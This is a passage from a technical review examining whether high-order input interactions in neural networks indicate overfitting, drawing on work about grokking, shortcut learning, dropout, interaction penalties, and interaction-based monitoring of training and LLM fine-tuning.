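Grokking doesn't always happen, though. Power and colleagues' network never generalised on x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, even when trained on 95% of the equations.

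### Whether order rises or falls during grokking

Whether grokking contradicts the claim that late, complex interactions are overfitted depends on what those interactions replace. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) describes the early solution to sparse parity as a dense one that uses many incidental patterns in the irrelevant values. If those patterns combine six or eight values each, the average order falls when the network groks, which would support the link between order and overfitting.

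Other measures of complexity do fall at grokking. *Topological Signatures of Grokking* (2026) tracks the local intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which a network's representations vary. On modular arithmetic, this dimension rose to 20–25 while the network memorised, then dropped to about 5 at grokking. This agrees with an explanation that *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reviews, in which a memorising circuit competes with a generalising one. Weight decay, which steadily shrinks a network's weights, favours the more efficient circuit.

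Nobody seems to have measured AND or OR interactions by order in a grokking network. *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (Lin and Wang, 2026) comes closest. It describes a network trained to classify whether two numbers between 0 and 47 had the same parity (both odd or both even), using 267 of the 2,304 possible pairs. In four runs, the researchers measured the share of activity in the last hidden layer that followed the numbers' joint parity. This share stayed near zero until around the time the network generalised, then rose.

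They also removed the joint parity from the network's output and checked how well the remainder fitted the training data. Its fit improved until around the moment of generalisation, then worsened. The joint parity therefore replaced something else in the network's output, but the researchers didn't break that down by interaction order. The four runs were also a favourable selection, since only 177 of 1,000 runs reached 95% test accuracy.

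*Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition* (2024) studies higher-order interactions among neurons, rather than input variables, on modular addition.

Merrill and colleagues' parity network would be a good place to test whether memorising produces the high-order interactions. One could compute all the interactions among the three relevant values and seven irrelevant ones at several points in training. If memorising is the cause, the effects of large sets that include irrelevant values should shrink as test accuracy jumps.

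Such a measurement could still miss when the learning happened. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) studied small networks that heavy label noise had kept from generalising on modular addition. An idealised network built from the periodic patterns in their weights reached 95.8% accuracy, while the original networks reached 0.40%. Interaction effects depend only on outputs, so they would probably not reveal a rule that exists in the weights but doesn't yet control the predictions.

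### Overfitting with effects of order one

The clearest case against the link between complexity and overfitting is one where a simple solution overfits and a more complex one generalises. *Benign Overfitting and Grokking in ReLU Networks for XOR Cluster Data* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses points in four clusters. Two clusters on opposite sides of the origin form one class, and two more along a perpendicular axis form the other. No flat boundary can separate these classes, because a boundary that puts one cluster on the correct side tends to put its opposite on the wrong side.

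In the experiments, a two-layer network learned from 200 points with 40,000 dimensions each, about 5% of them mislabelled. After a single training step, the network fitted every training label, including the wrong ones, but did no better than chance on new points. After more steps, it classified almost all new points correctly while still fitting the wrong labels. The researchers proved that this sequence occurs under certain conditions, including very high-dimensional data and a limited number of steps.

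The proof shows that after the first step the network is close to a linear classifier. A linear function adds up a separate contribution from each input, so all its interactions have order one, no matter how we group or mask the inputs.

It may seem odd that such a simple function can memorise wrong labels. After the first step, the network's score for a point is roughly proportional to

the sum of yᵢ · (xᵢ · x) over all training points i

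where yᵢ is the label, +1 or −1, and xᵢ · x measures how similar the two points are. With the settings from the experiments, a training point has a similarity of about 41,000 to itself. The other 199 points typically add or subtract about 13,000 in total, so the point's own label almost always decides the sign, even when that label is wrong.

A new point has no such term of its own, so its score mostly reflects a chance imbalance in the sample, such as one cluster having ten more points than its opposite. The imbalance pushes the two opposite clusters towards different classes even though they belong to the same one, so about half the answers are wrong.

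The network thus memorised about ten wrong labels with thousands of tiny first-order effects. It could do this because the data had 200 times as many dimensions as points. The mislabelled 4 from earlier is much harder to memorise this way, because it resembles thousands of correctly labelled images.

As training continues, the neurons align with the cluster directions, and the network learns to distinguish the two axes. The order of this better solution depends on how the axes lie. If they run at 45 degrees to two input variables, the class depends on the product of those variables, so the network stops overfitting by learning an interaction of order two. If each axis coincides with one variable, the function |x₁| − |x₂| is enough. This function has only effects of order one, so the overfitted network and the good one can't be told apart by their interaction order.

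Late generalisation can also happen in a model without interactions, where every effect has order one throughout training. Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, proved that linear regression with weight decay can fit its training data early, generalise badly for a long time and finally reach an arbitrarily small generalisation error.

### Why complex rules are harder to find

High order still makes some rules difficult to learn. The leap, introduced earlier, measures how many new variables a learner has to take in at once. Abbe and colleagues illustrate it with two functions of four variables hidden among d inputs, all coded as +1 or −1:

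- the staircase z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄;
- the single product z₁z₂z₃z₄.

The staircase and the single product both contain a term of order four, but the staircase has a leap of 1 and the product has a leap of 4. At the start of training, the strength of the signal that indicates which inputs matter is about d^(−(k−1)/2) for a product of k variables, where d is the number of inputs. With 100 inputs, this is 1 for z₁, the first step of the staircase, and 1/1,000 for the product of four.

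*The merged-staircase property* (2022) shows that a leap of 1 is necessary and nearly sufficient for two-layer networks to learn a function in a number of steps proportional to d.

One of Abbe and colleagues' simulations included an interaction of much higher order than those in the photograph experiments. The target was the sum of z₁ and the products of the first 5, 9 and 14 of 100 input variables. The network learned the terms one after another, and the test error dropped each time, including when it learned the interaction of order 14, which came last. Every training step used a fresh example, so the network had no fixed training set to memorise.

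The leap also affects how much data a network needs. The table gives rough numbers for 100 inputs, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The last column is a conjecture.

| Leap | Examples needed if the network sees each once | Examples needed if it can reuse them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| 6 | 10 billion | 1,000,000 |

A network trained on too few examples may fit them without learning the high-order pattern, and so do badly on new data. This overfitting comes from missing the pattern, so removing high-order interactions would not help.

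### Choosing the simplest function that fits

When several functions fit the training data equally well, networks often learn one of low degree. The degree of a function is the largest number of variables in any of its Fourier terms. This equals the highest order among its AND effects, although the Fourier terms and AND effects may spread their strength differently over the lower orders.

In *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (2023), Abbe, Bengio and colleagues studied what happens when some combinations of inputs never occur in training. They proved that certain simple models learn the function that fits the training data while putting as little weight as possible on the highest-degree terms. Encoder-only transformers, which read the whole input at once, tended to do the same in experiments. This tendency can weaken with very large learning rates and in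 some other network designs.

Suppose the true function is x₁x₂ + x₁x₃x₄, but x₁ equals 1 in every training example. The lowest-degree function that fits the training data exactly is x₂ + x₃x₄, which returns the negative of the correct answer whenever x₁ is −1.

Another of their examples is a majority vote among three people, with +1 for yes and −1 for no. In the training data, the first two voters never both vote no. The true function has degree three:

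(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃)/2

A function of degree two fits all the training data:

(x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₃)/2

The functions differ when the first two voters both vote no.

| Third vote | True majority | Lowest-degree fit |
|---|---|---|
| yes | −1 | +1 |
| no | −1 | −3 |

If only the third voter votes yes, the simpler function outputs that the motion has passed, although the other two voted against it. This function relies on a pattern that holds only in the training data, and its order is lower than that of the true function.

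*Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* (2024) proves that the lowest-degree fit uses only variables that changed during training, so it fails whenever the true function also depends on the others. This could happen to a network that trains on short sequences and then has to handle longer ones.

These examples depend on a gap in the training data. If the test set has the same gap, the difference between training and test loss will not reveal the mistake.

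### Shortcuts that pass an ordinary test

A shortcut is an easy pattern that predicts the label in the available data but has nothing to do with the task. For example, a network may identify an animal from the grass behind it. A network that uses a shortcut tends to score well on an ordinary test set, because the test photographs usually come from the same source as the training photographs.

*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) recounts a 2020 experiment in which Shah and colleagues made images by joining a handwritten digit to a small photograph. In one class, the digit was always 0 and the photograph showed a car. In the other, the digit was always 1 and the photograph showed a truck. Either half was enough to predict the class, but every network they trained relied on the digit and ignored the photograph. Larger networks, regularisation, adversarial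 training and combining several networks made no difference.

A 0 usually has a blank centre and a 1 usually has ink there, so a single patch could be almost enough to identify the class. A network that used this patch would fail to recognise vehicles if the digits and photographs no longer matched, even though it relied on only a simple, order-one effect.

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analysed such a competition mathematically. In their model, the true label depends on the product of two variables, an interaction of order two. The shortcut is a third variable, of order one, that agrees with the label most of the time.

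At first both features grow exponentially, but the shortcut's initial push is about √d times larger, where d is the number of inputs. The network soon classifies the samples where the shortcut works with high confidence. Those samples then contribute little to further learning, and the interaction hardly grows. If the shortcut is reliable enough, accuracy provably approaches 100% on the samples where it works and 0% on the others. A network trained on data without the shortcut would have learned the interaction in the same time.

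In one simulation, the shortcut agreed with the label in 90% of the samples. A network that uses only this shortcut scores 90% on an ordinary test set, but 50% if the shortcut becomes unrelated to the label. The gap between training and test loss doesn't reveal this problem, because each training step uses fresh samples from the same source as the test set.

The transfer test would not catch the shortcut either. If the held-out data contains the same shortcut, the test-trained model will probably learn it too, so the shortcut will count as generalisable.

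A network that learns a shortcut first can still learn the complex pattern later. When LaBonte and Muthukumar weakened the correlation, several neurons began to learn the interaction around step 500, and the network eventually classified both groups of samples correctly, while keeping the shortcut in a separate set of neurons. Learning the interaction improved the network on exactly the samples where the early, simple effect had failed.

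A network's preference for a shortcut depends on more than the shortcut's low order. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) cites research in which a network's use of a feature depends on how reliably the feature predicts the label and how easily the network can extract it. A grassy background is easy to extract, but it could appear as a high-order OR interaction because it covers many patches, any one of which may be enough to detect it.

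### When order does track the risk

The large number of possible high-order patterns is still a good statistical reason to distrust them when data are scarce. Suppose each input has 40 values, each +1 or −1, and we look for a product of some of these values that matches every training label. The table shows how many products would match if the labels were random.

| Training examples | Order one (40 products) | Order three (9,880) | Order five (658,008) |
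|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.04 | 9.6 | 643 |
| 20 | almost 0 | 0.01 | 0.6 |
| 30 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 0.0006 |

With ten examples, a match at order one is probably real, while a match at order five is almost certainly due to chance. With 30 examples, a match at any of these orders is strong evidence of a real pattern.

Order is therefore a reasonable guide to the risk of overfitting when the true function consists mostly of low-order patterns and there are few examples. Many photographs may meet the first condition, since a single patch often contains a good deal of information about the object. But high order is neither necessary nor sufficient for overfitting. The linear classifier on the XOR clusters overfitted with effects of order one, and the networks that learned parities generalised with interactions of order three and more.

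More data can also change which pattern a network should learn. Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the labels. A complex rule takes more bits to state, but a simple shortcut needs extra bits to correct its errors. If a shortcut is right 90% of the time, encoding the labels with it takes about 0.47 bits per example, so a perfect rule that takes 100 more bits to state gives a shorter total description after about 210 examples. If the shortcut is right 98% of the time, the perfect rule gives a shorter description only after about 710 examples.

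On a partly synthetic benchmark, neural networks switched between features in the same order as an ideal compressor. More data made the networks more robust in some cases, by ruling out a simple shortcut, and less robust in others, by letting them learn complex cues that were unreliable.

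## Whether suppressing high-order interactions reduces overfitting

High-order interactions often accompany overfitting, but they could be a symptom of it instead of a cause. One way to test this is to suppress them during training and see whether the network does better on new data. A narrower gap between training and test loss would not show that suppression helps, because anything that makes a network fit its training data less well can narrow the gap. If the training loss rises from 0.1 to 0.5 and the test loss stays at 1.0, the gap falls from 0.9 to 0.5, but the network does no better on new data.

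### How dropout affects interactions

Dropout is a common method against overfitting. At every training step, it sets each input or each hidden unit to zero with probability p. Lengerich, Xing and Caruana (2020), in *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects*, point out that an interaction among k variables survives a step only if all k variables do, which has a probability of (1 − p)^k. At p = 0.5, the effect of a single variable survives in 50% of steps and an interaction among five variables in 3.1%. (For four variables the paper gives 12.5%, but the formula gives 6.25%.)

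Their theorem concerns averages. Averaged over the random masks, an effect of order k shrinks to (1 − p)^k of its size, plus a remainder. The remainder vanishes if the effect is a product that becomes zero as soon as one of its variables does. Lengerich and colleagues define an effect as the part of a function that no smaller group of variables can account for across the data, which differs from an AND effect. But if masking means setting a variable to zero, the matching identity gives the same result for AND effects without any remainder:

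average output under dropout = v(∅) + Σ (1 − p)^|T| · I(T), summed over every non-empty set T

The claim about learning speed follows from this result. Training uses the gradient to adjust the network's weights. The part of the gradient that depends on k inputs jointly shrinks by the same factor, apart from a remainder that averages to zero over the data. Lengerich and colleagues therefore call (1 − p)^k an effective learning rate. This doesn't mean that, when p = 0.5, an interaction among five variables takes exactly 16 times as long to learn as the effect of a single variable.

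Most software also divides the surviving values by 1 − p to keep their average unchanged. The theorem omits this step, which exactly cancels the shrinkage for a product of k variables and leaves only noise. At p = 0.5, the product is 2^k times its normal size in one step out of 2^k and zero in the others. Its variance, relative to its squared normal size, is 1 for one variable and 31 for five. With this rescaling, dropout would still discourage high orders, but by making them unreliable, much as the noise behind the ridge penalty does in Ren and colleagues' regression.

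Dropout on hidden units is harder to relate to interaction order, because k then counts hidden units rather than input variables. If a single hidden unit responds to a combination of six patches, that combination counts as an effect of order one under dropout in that layer. *Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy* (2025) found that an MNIST network's hidden layer spread its information over far fewer neurons with dropout, but this is little evidence of how many pixels each neuron combines.

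### When dropout helps

Lengerich and colleagues first trained networks on pure noise, using 1,500 samples of 25 random inputs with random targets, so everything the networks learned was spurious. They measured the interactions by fitting decision trees of increasing depth to each network's outputs, since a tree of depth k can capture interactions among at most k variables. Dropout weakened the learned effects overall, and high-order interactions the most. When they widened the hidden layers from 32 to 128 units, dropout on hidden units made only a small difference, while dropout on the inputs worked as well as before.

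Suppressing high-order interactions can help only when there is nothing to learn. On New York bike-share data, where demand depends on interactions of orders two and three, the best dropout rate was zero, and networks with high dropout rates did worse on new data.

A third experiment varied the order of the true interaction. The researchers added k random features to a collection of texts in 20 categories, and added a 21st category that was correct whenever all k features exceeded 0.5. They report that the best dropout rate fell from 0.375 for k = 1 to 0.25 for k = 2 and 0.125 for k = 3. But accuracy differed very little between dropout rates. For k = 3, it was 39% without dropout, 41% at rates of 0.125 and 0.25, and 40% at 0.375 and 0.5, with a standard deviation of one to two points over five runs.

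Dropout can also help for reasons unrelated to the order of interactions among inputs. *Analytic theory of dropout regularization* (2025) derives that almost no dropout is best when the labels contain no noise, and that the best rate rises with the noise. In this account, dropout helps by making hidden units more independent, so that they fit less of the noise together. *Phase Diagram of Dropout for Two-Layer Neural Networks in the Mean-Field Regime* (2025) reports that dropout worked almost as well in an experiment that applied it only to the weight updates, where it never interrupted an interaction while the network was computing its output.

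### Penalising all interactions

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting and Boosting Dropout from a Game-Theoretic View*, found that images with wrong labels, once memorised, had stronger interactions than ordinary images, by 68% on MNIST, 81% on CelebA and 12% on Tiny-ImageNet. They then compared dropout with a penalty that adds the average strength of the interactions between pairs of hidden units to the training loss. To make overfitting more visible, they used only 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images.

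The table shows test accuracy and interaction strength (in units of 10⁻⁷) for two networks.

| Training | AlexNet accuracy | AlexNet interactions | VGG-11 accuracy | VGG-11 interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dropout or penalty | 66.2% | 21.73 | 61.9% | 9.26 |
| Dropout, p = 0.5 | 67.5% | 8.39 | 60.9% | 8.01 |
| Dropout, p = 0.9 | 57.0% | 3.93 | 28.5% | 2.69 |
| Penalty, weight 500 | 70.0% | 0.50 | 65.9% | 0.02 |
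| Penalty, weight 1,000 | 64.3% | 0.23 | 66.3% | 0.01 |

With a suitable weight, the penalty raised accuracy by about four points in both networks, a gain that no dropout rate achieved. BERT, trained on a tenth of the SST-2 film reviews, improved from 76.3% to 78.0% while its interaction strength fell by more than 99%. These gains were on new data, so the penalty did more than worsen the fit to the training data.

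But interaction strength predicts accuracy poorly. On VGG-11, dropout lowered both interaction strength and accuracy at every rate, while the penalty lowered interaction strength much further and raised accuracy. The comparison slightly favours the penalty, because it uses the best of five penalty weights, chosen by test accuracy.

The bigger problem for the question of order is that the penalty covers interactions of every complexity. Zhang, Li and colleagues found that most of the interaction strength in their VGG networks came from pairs of units in small contexts, where few other units were active. The improvement may therefore come largely from suppressing simple interactions.

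A penalty may also have to suppress interactions repeatedly, because training on the task can restore them. *The Quadrilateral Loss* (2026) tracks each variable's interactions under a similar penalty. In housing data, the interactions of median income ended up 113 times weaker than at their peak, but some interactions kept growing back late in training.

### Order as the size of the context

*Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2021) developed penalties for interactions of particular orders, and *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* extended this work in December 2025. Deng, Ren and colleagues use "order" to mean context size, which is the number of other variables visible when measuring the interaction between a pair, not the number of variables in the interaction.

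In a context S, the joint effect of variables i and j is

Δ(i, j, S) = v(S with i and j) − v(S with i) − v(S with j) + v(S)

The pair's interaction at context size m is the average of this quantity over all contexts of m variables. The strength at m is the absolute value of that interaction, averaged over pairs and samples.

In trained networks, the profile of this measure is U-shaped. The strength is high when fewer than about 10% or more than about 90% of the variables are visible, and low when about half are. The 2025 paper found this shape from early in training in image classifiers, language models, 3D point-cloud networks and networks for tabular data. Both papers call this pattern a bottleneck and conclude that networks have difficulty learning interactions of medium complexity.

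### Why the middle looks weak

The dip comes from averaging over many contexts. With ten variables, a pair has only one context of size zero and one of size eight, but 70 contexts of size four. If the pair's joint effect is positive in some of the 70 and negative in others, the average can be close to zero even though the effect is strong in each.

Deng and colleagues apply this argument to training. Gradients from different contexts partly cancel, so the signal for learning interactions with medium-sized contexts is weak. Their proof assumes that these gradients are independent and average to zero. They also replace the number of input variables with a smaller number to match the theoretical curve to real networks, reasoning that networks represent inputs redundantly.

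However, the measurement itself also cancels effects, regardless of training. If all 1,024 outputs for ten variables were independent random numbers, the average joint effect at context size four would be 1/√70, or about 12%, of its size at the smallest or largest context size. The profile would be U-shaped even though the network had learned nothing. Adding up the AND effects of the same random numbers by set size gives a hump at medium orders, as in an untrained network. The two profiles look like opposites because the first averages signed effects over contexts, while the second adds up absolute sizes.

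A network can also show strong joint effects at large context sizes without interactions among many variables. Suppose a pair has an AND effect of 1, and each of the other eight variables forms an AND interaction of −0.25 with that pair, as could happen if other patches repeat some of the pair's evidence. The pair's joint effect in a context of m variables is then 1 − 0.25m.

| Context size | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
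|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint effect | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Strength | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

The profile is a perfect U, even though every AND effect has order two or three. A penalty on large contexts would also act on these effects, so its results can't show whether large sets in particular cause overfitting.

### Training networks towards small or large contexts

The penalties compare two masked copies of an image. One copy shows a share r₂ of the patches, and the other shows a smaller share r₁ chosen from among them. The researchers subtract r₂/r₁ times the second copy's class scores from the first copy's. The contributions of individual patches cancel on average because they are proportional to the number of visible patches, so what remains comes from interactions. The researchers encourage these interactions by training the network to classify images from the difference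 alone, and suppress them by pushing the class probabilities computed from the difference towards equality.

They made small-context networks by suppressing contexts that include 70 to 100% of the patches, and large-context networks by suppressing contexts that include up to 50%. The papers call these low-order and high-order networks. In the table, each test loss is the sum of the training loss and the loss gap in the 2025 paper, and the accuracies come from Deng and colleagues. The two papers describe largely the same settings but may have used different training runs.

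| Network and data | Test loss: small / normal / large | Test accuracy (%): small / normal / large |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.48 / 0.58 / 0.77 | 87.0 / 88.5 / 88.7 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 0.46 / 0.51 / 0.62 | 90.0 / 90.5 / 90.8 |
| AlexNet, Tiny-ImageNet | 1.85 / 2.78 / 2.91 | 58.7 / 56.0 / 56.1 |
| VGG-16, Tiny-ImageNet | 1.98 / 2.99 / 3.36 | 55.6 / 56.2 / 55.4 |

Suppressing large contexts narrowed the gap between training and test loss in all four cases, for example from 0.58 to 0.38 for AlexNet on CIFAR-10 and from 2.98 to 1.75 for VGG-16 on Tiny-ImageNet. Part of this came from a worse fit to the training data, since training loss rose from 0.004 to 0.093 for AlexNet and from 0.006 to 0.226 for VGG-16. But test loss also fell, by 11 to 34%.

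Accuracy mostly did not improve. The small-context networks beat the normal ones in one of the four cases and were up to 1.5 points worse in the others. VGG-19, for which only accuracies are available, gained 2.5 points on Tiny-ImageNet and lost 0.9 on CIFAR-10. The large-context networks had the widest loss gaps but were slightly more accurate than the normal networks in five of the six comparisons.

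The effect on adversarial examples was larger. On the census records, normal networks with five and eight layers classified 38.2% and 39.3% of these examples correctly. The small-context networks reached 42.4% and 44.7%, while the large-context ones fell to 7.3% and 2.0%. On television news, the large-context networks lost only about five percentage points. For these experiments, Deng and colleagues combined encouraging and suppressing penalties and gave them ten times as much weight in the small-context networks as in the large-context ones, so the two groups are not matched.

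### Lower confidence as another explanation

A fall in test loss without a rise in accuracy suggests that the small-context networks are less confident in their mistakes. A wrong answer adds 6.9 to the total loss if the network gives the true class a probability of 0.001, but only 2.3 if that probability is 0.1.

The suppressing penalty could reduce confidence for reasons unrelated to context size. Halving all of a network's class scores also halves the difference between the two masked copies, which moves the probabilities computed from that difference closer to equal. This lowers the penalty without changing how the network combines patches.

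The large-context networks are a partial check on this, because they were trained with the same kind of penalty and their gap widened. But their penalty applies to images with at least half of the patches masked. A network can be unsure about those images and still be very confident about whole ones, which is harder under the small-context penalty.

A better check would rescale each network's scores on a separate set of images until its confidence matched its accuracy, then compare the test losses again. It would also help to tune weight decay, dropout and both context penalties until all the networks had the same training loss. *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* compares its penalties only with normal training. Lengerich and colleagues tried weight decay on their pure-noise data and found that it weakened interactions only modestly before it became so strong that the networks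 learned constant functions. They compared effects on interactions there, not performance on a real task.

Another useful comparison would be with a penalty that ignores order. *Spectral Regularization Allows Data-frugal Learning over Combinatorial Spaces* (2022) favours functions with few interactions, regardless of how many variables each interaction involves. If this reduced overfitting as much as penalizing high-order interactions, at the same training loss, the number of interactions would matter more than their order.

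None of these experiments penalised AND effects according to the size of their sets, which would be the most direct test of the claim about overfitting. In the twelve networks studied in *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?*, nearly all the transferable interactions were of orders one to three, so penalising interactions of order four and above might do little harm. But some interactions of order six transferred in Zhang, Ren and Lou's experiment, which suggests that the penalty might also remove patterns that help on new images.

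## Diagnosing overfitting from interactions in a trained network

High-order interactions could reveal overfitting even if suppressing them doesn't help. But developers can already test for overfitting simply by computing the loss on held-out data. An interaction test would be worth running only if they could learn something more from it, such as which inputs a network handles with overfitted patterns, or whether it has overfitted when there is no held-out data to check.

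### The procedure

The experiments described so far suggest this procedure:

1. Choose a set of samples and about ten input variables in each.
2. Run the network on every masked version of every sample and record the log-odds of the correct answer.
3. Split the outputs into AND and OR parts, compute the effects and keep the salient ones.
4. Add up the positive and the negative effects at each order, and average these sums over the samples.
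5. Compare the resulting profile with a reference.

Step 2 needs a small change when a language model's answer has several tokens. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs*, sum the log-odds of all tokens in the target answer, each computed given the tokens before it.

Choosing a reference to compare the network with is the hardest part, because there is no standard profile for a healthy network. Ren et al. use earlier checkpoints of the same network, saved during training. He et al. use a model trained on the test data. *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* fits its decay and spindle curves to a single profile. However, the decay curve starts from the interactions of the fully converged network, so this method can't monitor training in progress. For a finished network, the size of the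 spindle curve can be interpreted only if one knows how large it usually is in similar networks that generalise well.

### What it costs

With ten variables, each sample needs 1,024 runs of the network. A profile averaged over 200 images therefore takes 204,800 runs, while computing the ordinary loss on the 10,000 validation images of Tiny-ImageNet takes 10,000. Ren and colleagues report a time of about two hours for 200 images. At that speed, following a network over 20 checkpoints takes about 42 hours. With 20 variables, each image needs 1,048,576 runs, or about 11 hours if the time grows in proportion.

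Zhang, Cheng and colleagues describe several faster methods in their 2026 paper. The AND formula is a Möbius transform, and for n variables with K salient interactions, the computation needed for the Sparse Möbius Transform grows as nK log n. SPEX (Spectral Explainer) finds the important interactions in the long inputs of language models. ProxySPEX, from 2025, scales further by fitting a substitute model that takes little computation to the network's behaviour around one input.

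The table compares nK log n with the full calculation for 100 salient interactions. The last column leaves out constant factors, so it shows how the number of runs grows, not the actual number.

| Variables | Masked versions in the full calculation | nK log n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 3,300 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 8,600 |
| 100 | about 10^30 | 66,000 |
| 1,000 | about 10^301 | 1,000,000 |

The sparse methods probably save nothing at ten variables, but at 100 there is no alternative to some kind of approximation.

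Methods that avoid the full calculation rely on interactions being sparse. They look for a few strong interactions, so they might miss the suspected sign of overfitting, which is a concentration of many weak interactions at medium orders. One could check this on ten variables with a deliberately overfitted network by comparing a method's results with the full calculation, which gives the right answer.

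Zhang, Cheng and colleagues also suggest using phrases or whole sentences as variables, which makes the calculation much shorter. Grouping changes the orders, so profiles are comparable only if they use the same grouping.

### Deciding when to stop training

Early stopping means ending training when the loss on held-out data stops improving. According to He and colleagues, interactions can be used to identify accurately when overfitting begins, which gives a principled way to choose the stopping point. Ren and colleagues, who treat the return of higher-order interactions as the start of overfitting, note that no clear mathematical boundary separates underfitting from overfitting.

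The invented training run below shows why this matters.

| Epoch | Training loss | Held-out loss | Average order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| 20 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| 40 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 80 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 3.1 |

Stopping as soon as the average order starts to rise would end this run at epoch 10, with a held-out loss of 2.1. Ordinary early stopping would select epoch 40, with a loss of 1.5. A cutoff at an average order of 2.5 would give the same epoch, but finding that cutoff requires the held-out loss.

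If the cutoff also worked on the next run, a developer could train on all the available data, including the part normally held back, and stop when the average order reached 2.5. But the average order depends on the variables, the mask and the network's confidence, so a cutoff from one run may not suit another. The method of He and colleagues always needs held-out data, which it uses to train the second network.

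### Monitoring the fine-tuning of language models

The most direct attempt to use interactions for monitoring is a 2026 paper by Zhang, Cheng and colleagues on supervised fine-tuning, which trains an existing language model further on examples of good answers. They followed seven runs with models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. Four runs trained for emotion recognition, two for legal reasoning and one for following general instructions. The runs used LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

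At each point in a run, they sorted the interactions into three groups:

- **Preserved:** salient before fine-tuning and at every point since.
- **Removed:** salient before fine-tuning but not now.
- **Newly emerged:** all other interactions that are salient now.

Most removals happened very early, for example within the first 1,000 training steps. The removed interactions were mostly high-order, their positive and negative effects almost completely cancelled, and hardly any of them appeared in a second model. Few new interactions emerged in this stage, but many emerged later, again mostly high-order, as the loss gap widened. The preserved interactions were mostly low-order, and in most cases the second model shared more than half of their strength.

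The researchers conclude that fine-tuning consists mainly of a short clean-up followed by a long period of overfitting, and that interactions could show when to stop. In their main experiments, they don't compare this stopping point with one based on held-out loss. A fixed number of steps would be a poor rule, because 1,000 steps cover 8,000 examples with a batch size of eight and 64,000 with a batch size of 64.

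The transfer test is also weaker here than in the work on images. The second model is a different language model fine-tuned for the same task, not a model trained on held-out data, so patterns that both models have memorised can pass the test.

The group definitions create another problem, because an interaction that drops below the salience threshold even once can never count as preserved again. If it returns, it counts as newly emerged. Suppose an interaction near the threshold has a 70% chance of being salient at each checkpoint, independently of the others. The chance that it stays in the preserved group for ten checkpoints is 0.7^10, or about 3%. The preserved group therefore ends up with the strongest interactions, while the newly emerged group includes weak ones that were there all along. However, this doesn't explain why so many new interactions appeared late, after the preserved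 group had settled.

The researchers also computed the test loss from each group of interactions alone to find out which ones matter for predictions. Preserved and early-emerging interactions gave a lower loss than removed and late-emerging ones, but this result mostly repeats the finding about cancellation. The calculation leaves out the model's output on the fully masked prompt, so a group whose effects add up to zero gives the target token a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69, while a group that adds up to +3 gives a probability of 0.95 and a loss of 0.05. Any group whose effects cancel will therefore look useless, even if its interactions correct important mistakes on particular prompts.

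### Confusing samples

One can also compute a profile for a single input, and so try to flag the inputs on which a network has overfitted. This is the purpose of the confusing samples that Zhang, Cheng and colleagues proposed in February 2025. By their definition, a confusing sample is one that the network classifies using interactions that don't generalise. To find these samples, they compute the average order of a sample's interactions:

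average order = Σ k · J(k) / Σ J(k), summed over all orders k

Here J(k) is the total strength of the positive and negative interactions of order k. The paper classes samples with a high average as confusing but sets no cutoff. The score leaves out cancellation because the researchers rarely found high-order interactions that didn't cancel.

This score is based on the assumption that high-order interactions don't generalise. It doesn't measure whether a sample's interactions generalise, so it can't provide evidence for that assumption. It also doesn't account for how strong the interactions are.

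| | Strength at order one | Strength at order five | Average order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 20 | 8 | 2.1 |
| Image B | 0.2 | 0.8 | 4.2 |

Image A has ten times as much fifth-order strength as image B, but image B counts as the more confusing one.

The researchers compared confusing samples with hard samples, defined as those with the highest average loss during training. To guarantee some hard samples, they took three images from each of nine classes and relabelled them as the tenth. Most hard samples had many high-order interactions that cancelled, and most easy samples had mainly low-order ones. But some hard samples had few interactions of any kind, and some confusing samples were easy because they also had many low-order interactions that made the network confident.

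The average order therefore contains some information that the loss doesn't. Whether this information is useful depends on how often networks misclassify confusing samples, compared with other samples of similar loss or confidence. The paper doesn't report these error rates.

### Why the early layers seem to decide

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues investigated why confusing samples differ so much between networks by copying early layers from other trained networks, then varying one thing at a time. The table lists the two experiments described earlier and two comparisons of the later layers, all on CIFAR-10.

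| Difference between the two networks | Confusing test samples |
|---|---|
| Early layers | almost completely different |
| Training images (separate sets of 1,000) | more similar |
| Starting parameters of the later layers | similar |
| Design of the later layers (ResNet-32 or ResNet-56) | similar |

The first three comparisons gave similar results for BERT-Tiny on film reviews, where the first transformer block served as the early layers. According to the researchers, the early layers play the decisive role because they are harder to optimise than later ones.

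The paper shows the overlap as scatter plots, with one network's average order on each axis, and gives no percentages or correlations. The overlap could easily be measured by listing the 100 images out of 1,000 with the highest average order in each network and counting how many appear on both lists. Two unrelated lists would share about ten images by chance.

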